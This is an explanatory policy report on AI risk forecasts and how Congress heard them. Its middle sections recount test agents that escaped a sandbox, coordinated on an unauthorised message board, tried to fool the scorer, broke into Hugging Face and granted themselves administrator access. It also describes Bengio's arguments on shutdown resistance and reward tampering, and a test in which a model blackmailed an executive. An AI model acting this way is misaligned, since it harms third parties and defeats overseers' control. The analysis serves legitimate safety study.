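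Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. More of the AI group than the internet group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps come in sequence, so a few people who got far would raise the count at many of them. Hong and colleagues estimated across all tasks that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold effect therefore looks unlikely for those models and users.

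The participants' habits help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in text. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to examine. The models also often got exact DNA sequences wrong, and beginners could not tell. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

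The researchers made success easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, and by letting participants do the tasks separately. But participants worked alone in four-hour sessions and could not study at home, whereas an attacker could spend a year on the project with friends. The models tested are also well over a year old, and none was AGI.

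The trial would have been more informative about AGI if it had included a third group of novices who could phone an experienced virologist at any time. An AGI should give advice about as good as the virologist's, so this group's success rate would have suggested how much advice alone could help an amateur. If most of them had failed too, the danger would depend more on AI that can do the physical work through robots.

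### What biosecurity forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. If the annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would be about 3% in the first case and about 14% in the second.

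Most of the panel did not expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. After that result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% implied by the first panel's forecast. The two panels had different members, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind.

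The experts' conditional forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. They gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but 1.5% for a good test score, which is surely less alarming. Some may have thought influenza a poor choice for an attacker, and others may have given the test too much weight.

The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they were asked to assume three safeguards: companies prevent users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, governments ban the publication of the most capable models' weights, and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The ban matters because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and open models are only months behind the best ones. DNA screening would still work after an open model caught up, so it is probably the safer investment.

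Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. After learning the results, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it.

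On these figures, a fivefold gain in amateurs' skill raises the risk less than fivefold. Someone still has to want to cause an epidemic, and the institute's definition includes accidental laboratory leaks, most of which don't involve amateurs. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That assumes very slow progress, though AI has already reached one milestone in this field about five years earlier than forecast. Repeating the trial with current models would be a good way to check this assumption, and would cost far less than preparing for the wrong threat.

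### Hacking without a laboratory

Knowing how to carry out an attack brings an amateur much closer to doing it with computer attacks than with biological ones, because hacking doesn't require a laboratory and an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far they get in long simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI (2026) cites the institute's results as evidence that its recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, are getting better at keeping up long attacks that take many steps. The tests don't measure how much a beginner could achieve with the version that companies sell, which has filters against such use.

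Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described a real attack to senators in September 2026. An AI system directed an attacker towards the part of a Mexican water utility's network that controls its equipment, then tried thousands of passwords. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" more than it was inventing new attacks on industrial equipment. If he is right, ordinary precautions still work, but the many small utilities that neglect them are now in more danger.

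### Bengio's argument about loss of control

In the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, explains how AI might escape control. Like Mitre, he warns that an AI may resist being turned off, and he argues that almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to, even if nobody told it to survive. Somebody could also deliberately give an AI the goal of surviving. Such an AI could copy itself to other computers and influence people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks. If robots could eventually do everything it needed, it might get rid of humans so that they couldn't turn it off.

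Bengio also warns that a sufficiently capable AI trained by reinforcement learning might take over the system that rewards it instead of doing the task. He expects a race between companies or countries to make loss of control more likely, because developers in a hurry take less care.

Mitre cites Bengio in his warning about "artificial entities", so the two are not independent forecasts.

Bengio's argument is strongest for an AI that does whatever makes success most likely. An AI that works on a task for a few hours and then stops has much less to gain from surviving. Companies could build the second kind, but customers want agents that keep going past obstacles. It is hard to train this persistence without also encouraging agents to get around obstacles their operators put there on purpose.

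### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, consists of hacking problems. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, but it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

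Some of the problems were impossible by mistake. Agents given these problems looked for ways to cheat, and within four hours they could produce the correct answer to any problem in the test. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they got their answers. They therefore tried to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first account had described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

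The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to concern hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The agents did more damage to OpenAI's security, reading 956 stored secrets and gaining administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

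OpenAI was slow to notice. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents using a message board but decided not to stop the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. It later paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

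Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. For four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Players in RAND's exercise about runaway AI faced similar uncertainty about who was responsible, and some wanted to treat the simulated attack as an act of war.

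### Other companies' incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had given the models internet access.

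That is about one incident in every 47,000 runs, a low rate that can still produce many incidents at a large company because it carries out so many runs. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies and wants companies to investigate the motives behind the serious ones.

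### Warning shots or badly run tests?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told the same senators as Gaudette that the incidents were "our warning shots". The attack on Hugging Face matches only some of what Bengio predicted.

| Bengio's warning | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| An AI pursues things nobody asked for because they help it reach its goal | Agents obtained internet access, passwords and one another's help |
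| An AI interferes with the system that rewards it | Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool or alter the scorer |
| An AI tries to survive | Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others |
| An AI manipulates people | Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans |

Some agents ended their own runs, giving up their chance of passing, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. This is evidence against a general drive to survive, at least in these models.

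Many people who examined the attack think the agents were only trying too hard to pass a test. OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their training teaches them otherwise. On this view, the lesson is to fix the tests, because OpenAI had turned off its filters, set impossible problems, left a way onto the internet and missed the alarms, and Anthropic had mistakenly left a connection open.

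This explains well how the agents got out, but it doesn't fully explain why they then attacked another company. Nothing the investigators reported suggests a plan that went beyond the test. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI's own investigation found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by methods the company hadn't intended. Better network security would contain agents with that habit, but it wouldn't remove the habit.

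Anthropic's incidents suggest that behavior depends on the model as well as the test. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the company's three models behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. If an open connection alone explained the incidents, the models should have behaved much the same, although the tests were not identical.

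Difficulty evidently encouraged the agents to cheat, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%. Impossible tasks also come up at work, where managers often ask for things that nobody can deliver on time. An agent that reacts to an impossible sales target or broken software as these agents reacted to ExploitGym could do a lot of harm in an ordinary company.

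The agents' lack of lasting aims is only partly reassuring. Most of the activity stopped when most of their runs ended, which makes them much less like Mitre's independent actors. But on 19 July another OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left exposed and used it to give itself administrator access. Short-lived agents can therefore make things easier for later ones without any of them planning it. The harm to a hospital whose computers fail is also the same whether the agent responsible was pursuing a test score or its own survival.

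The evidence has important gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at a single week of activity. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They inferred the models' motives from their written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influences them. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

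The incidents support the warning that capable agents will break rules to reach a goal, but offer little support for the claim that such agents want survival or power for its own sake. They were a partial loss of control by the usual definition, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, but OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had been paying attention.

### What an extinction would require

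In a 2025 report, a RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction, the most extreme outcome. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten human extinction, then tried to disprove this using nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not examine whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

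RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. Engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, though a huge secret release of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Causing extinction by any of these means would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

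To cause human extinction, an AI would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had none of these. They depended entirely on OpenAI's computers, and the systems they controlled held data and software, not weapons or factories.

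The study covers only threats that people already understand, so it can't rule out new ones that a superintelligence might invent. Extinction is also a very high threshold for defence planning, since a disease that killed 99.99% of people would not qualify, as more than 800,000 would still be alive. The Sociable reports that RAND's team thought AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

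Vermeer opposes stopping AI development over such an uncertain danger, because people would lose AI's benefits. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases. Disease surveillance is especially worthwhile because it would help against natural viruses as well as those made by an amateur or an AI.

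## What have legislators been told, and how?

Members of Congress hear most forecasts of AGI in committee hearings. Each witness submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes, and answers questions from members, who usually get five minutes each. The majority party picks most of the witnesses. Since 2023 the hearings have been spread across committees responsible for defence, law, competition with China, government oversight and homeland security, so few members have heard the whole argument, from when AGI might arrive to what its military effects would be.

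### From dismissal to a Manhattan Project

On 18 July 2023, a House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on AI on the battlefield. Near the end, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said Elon Musk had told him and the chairman that AGI was five to six years away. He asked the three witnesses for their own estimates.

According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called Musk's timeline "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, agreed, saying AGI was obviously not coming in five years, although research was heading that way. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said AGI was "an ill-defined concept" and that predicting its date often distracted people from the technology already in use.

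Musk's forecast was bolder than Khanna's paraphrase. Six days before the hearing, Musk had said he would be surprised if "digital superintelligence", meaning a system smarter than any human at anything, did not exist in about five or six years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*. Khanna made an understandable mistake, since Musk also used the term AGI in that conversation, but the paraphrase lowered the standard and left out how confident Musk was.

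Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* then incorrectly reported that all three witnesses had said AGI would take longer than Musk predicted. Wang had given no date. Kitchen and Mahmoudian had rejected a five-year timeline without offering another figure or much of a reason. Members therefore learned that two experts disagreed with Musk, but got little they could use to decide who was right.

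Yoshua Bengio gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a different view that same month. He said human-level AI, which he had once thought was decades or more away, might come within a few years or a couple of decades.

The same subcommittee heard from former AI company insiders on 17 September 2024. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, said a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. He warned of AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks on their own or help create biological weapons. He also said there were long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He asked for legal protection for employees who report dangers, and for outside scrutiny of the companies.

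Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Congress that many people inside AI companies thought they might build AGI within 10 to 20 years, and some thought it could take only one to three. She asked Congress to require more openness from developers, support independent audits and better ways of measuring AI, and protect whistleblowers.

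Toner was also relaying other people's forecasts, but she handled them much better than Khanna had handled Musk's. She said whose beliefs they were, gave a range, and warned that AGI had no settled definition, though senators still could not tell how many people she meant by "some."

Two months later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

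The commission defined AGI both as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive areas and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard without meeting the second, so Congress would not have known when the programme had succeeded. The commission did not give a date for AGI or a probability that the programme would work.

### Three hearings in 2025

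Mitre made a much smaller request to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 25 March 2025. He asked that officials check the next National Defense Strategy against his five problems. The request did not depend on when AGI might arrive, so senators could accept it without deciding whether Saunders or Kitchen was right.

The China committee's hearing on 25 June 2025 was much more dramatic. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by saying the country was in "a new Cold War". The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

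Clark said he believed that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He warned that people could misuse such systems and that the systems could do things their creators did not intend. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, his main requests were stronger controls on chip exports to China, more federal capacity to test models, and faster use of AI by federal agencies, especially in intelligence.

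Beall gave no date for AGI but cited a "San Francisco consensus" that it might come before anyone was prepared. He said superintelligence in the wrong hands could destroy electric grids, create incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. To win the commercial race with China, he wanted tighter limits on Chinese access to American technology and faster adoption of AI by American forces. For the race against time, he wanted a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. He said the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

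These requests partly conflict. Faster adoption and less regulation would help the United States win Beall's first race, but they would also leave less time for the tests he wanted before the second race ended. He told members that the two countries' relative speed is what counts, and that the United States could keep accelerating while slowing China down. That could preserve the American lead if export controls were effective, but he also told the committee that smugglers had moved an estimated 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.

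Mahnken made no forecast of AGI. He expected China's armed forces to look to AI for the best solution to a military problem, because they treat war as a science. He worried less that AI would give them that solution than that they would trust it to do things it could not do. He said this might be a way for China "to not win a war but get into a war". His testimony was unusual for the hearing because ordinary AI could create the danger he described if a commander trusted it too much.

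Members brought up the Manhattan Project themselves. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark said it was partly wrong because private companies, not the government, were building advanced AI, but he liked the idea of concentrating energy and computing power in the United States. Neither discussed whether a lead would last or what it would do against a nuclear-armed rival, although Torres's claim depends on both.

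On 17 September 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee heard from Samuel Hammond; Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association; and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, began by saying that some experts expected AGI within a few years and others thought it decades away, if possible at all. In the transcripts of these hearings, few other chairs began with the range of expert opinion.

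Hammond told members that AI research done by AI would bring a sudden jump in the power of the leading models, though he did not know where it would stop. He asked the government to monitor the most advanced systems as they developed, keep the best chips from China, and fund research on controlling AI. Fabrizio, whose association represents more than 1,200 companies, talked mainly about products already on sale and asked for a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws. Turner Lee was "far more skeptical" of AGI and wanted Congress to deal first with fraud, bias and lost jobs. She reasoned that too little is known, which justifies uncertainty but doesn't make AGI more likely to arrive late than early.

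### After the attack on Hugging Face

The Senate's next major hearing on the subject, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", took place on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and after Anthropic had reported incidents of its own. The subcommittee that held it normally deals with disasters, the District of Columbia and the census. The witnesses listed by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee included Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos.

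Senators could now ask about events as well as forecasts. Hobbhahn could cite the summer's incidents as warnings, and Gaudette could describe an attempted attack on a water utility. These events provided much stronger evidence of what AI agents can do to computers, but they didn't help settle whether AGI would make one country dominant.

Daniel Kokotajlo also testified that day and, unlike most witnesses, put a probability on his forecast of automated AI research. He did so in one sentence, so five minutes of testimony is evidently long enough to include a probability.

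Other public bodies have heard warnings. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks with witnesses from the laboratories and people who had recently left them, according to the television station KSAT.

### How 2029 became 2026

In September 2025, Hammond gave his own date for AGI only because Mace asked. She told him Musk had said the "singularity" could come as early as 2026, and asked what the word meant and how soon it would happen. Hammond said it could mean a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or the point at which AIs can build their own successors. He called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" but thought AI would cross something like that threshold this decade. Pressed further, he cited Kurzweil's prediction of human-level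 AI by 2029 and said he leaned towards that date.

Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, then used her five minutes to ask about jobs and inequality. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, spoke next and told Hammond that Hammond had said the singularity would come in 2026. McGuire immediately asked Turner Lee when she expected it, so Hammond had no chance to reply. No one, including Hammond, corrected the claim later in the hearing.

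The mistake also affected the next two answers. Turner Lee said she was "a little less optimistic" and expected the singularity to take longer, and Fabrizio said she felt the same way. All three expected it later than 2026, but anyone reading only that exchange would conclude that Hammond disagreed with the other two about 2026. Their disagreement may have been large, but the answers to McGuire's question do not show it, because "longer than 2026" could mean 2027 or never.

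McGuire had heard 2026 several times within half an hour and remembered the wrong speaker. Hammond's opening statement had included Clark's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, and Mace had just quoted Musk's forecast of 2026. McGuire also said he wanted quick answers, and he did not ask the witness best placed to correct him.

The exchange also mixed up different milestones. Kurzweil's 2029 date is for human-level AI; in a later book, he put the singularity at 2045. Hammond made the further assumption that AI that can build its successors would arrive at about the same time as human-level AI, which is reasonable if automated research leads quickly to AGI. In 78 minutes, members heard dates for the singularity, human-level AI and "transformative AI", and Hammond also thought "superintelligent" AI mathematicians were plausible by the end of 2025.

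### One witness, several forecasts

Clark's date changed within a single hearing without any help from members.

| Occasion | How Clark put it |
|---|---|
| Opening statement | Powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Asked about state laws | Anthropic expects "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026 |
| Asked about federal and state rules | Very powerful systems will come in "single-digit years" |
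| Asked who should pay for infrastructure | A conversation about the changes to society will be needed in three or four years |
| Asked when tests should be ready | Powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

These answers can all be consistent, since a technology might be buildable in 2026, spread by 2028 and transform society by 2029. But "arrives" is a stronger claim than "could be buildable", which allows for a small chance. Clark probably didn't mean to strengthen his claim, since people often shorten a forecast when they repeat it. Three months later, Hammond quoted him as expecting transformative AI "as soon as" the end of 2026, which kept some of the original doubt.

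The same forecast can lead legislators to different decisions depending on how it is worded. Suppose a researcher sees a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2040. She could truthfully tell one committee that AGI might come in 2026, another that she leaned towards 2029, and a third that there was a one in five chance it would not arrive by the end of 2040. The first committee might rush through emergency powers, while the third might decide to do nothing.

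No witness at the two 2025 House hearings gave a probability of AGI, and no member asked for one. A member could have asked each witness how likely AI was to be able to do a stated list of jobs by the end of 2030. The answers would have been rough but comparable. Members could then have asked how likely that development would be to give one country a decisive advantage, a question that almost never came up at these hearings.

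### Short answers and vivid stories

The time limit favours witnesses who have something definite to say. In June 2025, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Mahnken which rules were essential for an international agreement on AI. Mahnken began to explain that uncertainty about AI left the world far from such an agreement. Moulton, short of time, cut in to ask about first steps instead. Beall then quickly listed strategic stability, autonomous weapons and superintelligence as subjects for an agreement. He added that AI might surpass people in intelligence by as much as people surpass snails.

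Beall's list was more useful to a legislator who had to write something down. But Mahnken's answer may have been more accurate, since governments can't easily agree on limits for a technology when they don't know what it will do. With more time, he might have said which uncertainties mattered and how to reduce them.

Yes-or-no questions also obscure differences between witnesses. In September, McGuire asked all three witnesses whether the stakes of AI development were very high, and they all agreed. Members learned nothing about AGI from this, because Fabrizio could have been thinking of lost sales, Turner Lee of biased lending, and Hammond of losing control of AI.

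Members also simplified experimental results. Clark told the China committee that Claude Opus 4, in a test set at a fictional company, had sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. He added that this was an extreme test, that other companies' models behaved similarly, and that nobody had yet seen this behaviour in the real world. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked about a test in which a model could let a man die to save itself. Clark again began to explain that researchers use extreme cases and that models sometimes act this way. Krishnamoorthi asked if the answer was yes, and Clark said that was correct. His final answer left out how extreme the test was and that models only sometimes act this way, both of which matter a lot when estimating the risk.

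Earlier, Krishnamoorthi had played a clip from *The Matrix*, a 1999 science-fiction film, in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He called the machines a form of AGI and said China was making an "all-out push" to dominate the technology. Chinese policy documents give a much more mixed picture, and no witness had predicted such an army. The clip got attention, and he used it to introduce a definition and a bill, but it gave members a memorable image of a disaster without any indication of how likely it was.

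He also displayed a remark attributed to OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing AGI. A few minutes later, Beall referred to this and said the architects of these systems "are purchasing remote bunkers". Beall had turned one scientist's reported remark into a claim that several people were already buying bunkers. The error is small, but he used the claim as a reason to take the danger of superintelligence seriously.

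Some of the best questions got no spoken answer. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, and whether that could harm everyone even if the United States managed its systems well. Her question challenges the usual assumption that a Chinese lead is dangerous mainly because China would use it.

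Written statements partly make up for these problems because witnesses can use them to define terms, cite sources and include caveats. Mace said members had read the statements before the September hearing. But reporters and voters are much more likely to watch a clip of a hearing than to read the written statements.

### Who gains from the advice?

Many witnesses have asked Congress for policies that would help their employers.

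| Witness | Employer | Request | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Scale AI | Collect the Pentagon's data in one place and label it for AI | Scale prepares data for AI, and the Pentagon was already its customer |
| Clark | Anthropic | Export controls, more electricity for AI, faster federal adoption | Weaker Chinese competition, more power for data centres, a large customer |
| Fabrizio | Consumer Technology Association | A pause in enforcing state AI laws | Lower legal costs for members |
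| Mitre | RAND | Take AGI seriously and plan for it | More demand for RAND's research |

Wang's testimony shows that a witness's interests can favour dismissing AGI as well as predicting it. In 2023, he told members that AGI should not meaningfully affect their plans and that the Pentagon should make better use of the 22 terabytes of data it produced each day. Less than two years later, he co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which treats a rival's superintelligence as a threat to a state's survival. Better models may well have changed his mind, but his 2023 advice suited his company, which sold data services for the AI of the day.

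A commission's members can also have conflicts of interest. When the US–China commission called for an AGI programme, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces.

Clark's dates for powerful AI made his requests seem urgent, since Congress would have less reason to hurry if the technology were 30 years away. He repeated Anthropic's call for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, and told the China committee that the United States would lose the race without energy. When another member asked how the government and industry could work together, he called federal adoption of AI an "amazing opportunity" and said companies were there to partner.

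Khanna asked Clark whether some high-risk systems should have to pass an outside organisation's check. Clark said it was too early, because the government and companies first had to agree on tests, ideally within a year. That deadline, June 2026, was about six months before the date he gave for powerful AI. There is a good argument for not requiring a test that doesn't exist, but Congress usually needs more than six months to pass a law, so his schedule made it likely that powerful AI would arrive before any binding requirement.

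Clark also played down any conflict between safety and speed. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked if getting safety right might make the country lose the race. Clark compared AI safety to seat belts and airbags, which helped car companies sell more cars, and said Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off. Mahnken thought too much emphasis on safety could certainly slow the country down. In November 2026, Anthropic gave up speed for safety by delaying training of its next model, partly to improve security and alignment.

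House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal contracts and payments from foreign governments, but not to explain how their employers would profit from the policies they request. At the June hearing, nobody asked Clark how much Anthropic would gain from tighter limits on Chinese rivals. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him how the company handled conflicts of interest, but she referred to staff who had worked in the Biden administration or at the charity Open Philanthropy. Clark answered that Anthropic wanted to win the race and make reliable technology.

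A policy can be right even if its advocates benefit from it. Export controls might both protect the country and help Anthropic, and Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has an interest in opposing them. Members would learn more by hearing from both companies together, along with someone who sells neither chips nor models. But independent researchers rarely see unreleased models. Saunders and Toner were valuable witnesses because they had seen a company from the inside and no longer had to defend it, although former insiders can have grievances.

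### The case for early testimony

Despite these faults, Congress heard some important warnings in time to act on them. In March 2025, Mitre described an AI that might "break out of the box" and act across the internet against its operators' intentions. In June, Clark warned the China committee about systems doing things their creators did not intend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a year after both warnings.

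Neither witness predicted that attack, and legislators could not have prevented it just by believing them. But both witnesses had made requests specific enough to act on. Clark wanted the federal government to be able to test models, including for misbehaviour like blackmail, and Hammond wanted it to monitor the most advanced systems closely so that it would not be "the last one to know". After the attack, OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents were responsible, and it chose which outside investigators to invite.

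Waiting for firmer evidence would also have been risky, because Congress is slow. It ordered the Pentagon to set up its AGI committee nine months after Mitre testified, and the committee's report is due 13 months after that. Even if his testimony led directly to the committee, going from a warning to a study would take 22 months. A response that slow to a sudden new AI capability would probably come too late.

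Public testimony also leaves a record. The September 2025 witnesses spoke under oath and a stenographer transcribed their testimony, so anyone can check what Hammond said before McGuire misquoted him. Private meetings leave much less evidence. Krishnamoorthi mentioned in June that Clark had told him at an earlier meeting about testing Claude on his own diary. If Clark also gave members dates for AGI in private, nobody can hold him to them.

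Legislators' questions can improve a forecast as well as distort it. Mace got Hammond to give his own forecast date, which he had left out of his spoken statement. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall where the red line was, and Beall put it at AI systems that can build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja later proposed a similar line for deterring a race to superintelligence. Beall's line is still vague, but a government could at least try to monitor it, which would be impossible with a "San Francisco consensus".

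### The bills

Krishnamoorthi used the June 2025 hearing to announce an AGI Safety Act. It would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to follow the laws that apply to humans. These requirements, which he called "common sense", are hard to turn into rules. Three months later, Hammond told Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, that getting autonomous systems to follow human values reliably was an unsolved problem. Many laws that apply to humans also depend on intent and carry prison sentences, so the bill would have to specify when a company is responsible for what its AI does.

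In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Blumenthal had chaired the hearing with Saunders and Toner a year earlier. The bill would require developers to put the most advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before release. The programme would test for dangers such as loss of control, and the department would study how the government might oversee superintelligence, including by nationalising its development. The bill is closer to an enforceable rule than Krishnamoorthi's proposal, because the government can require a company to submit its systems for testing even if nobody agrees on what AGI is.

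Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that also addresses Saunders's request for protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would stop companies from punishing employees who report AI dangers or lawbreaking. The bill would be useful at any level of AI capability and would give Congress better evidence about the companies' forecasts, because employees could report when a company's public claims differed from what it knew.

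The AGI measure that did become law, the order for the Pentagon's steering committee, is the least demanding. It requires a study but doesn't restrict any company or fund a race to build AGI.

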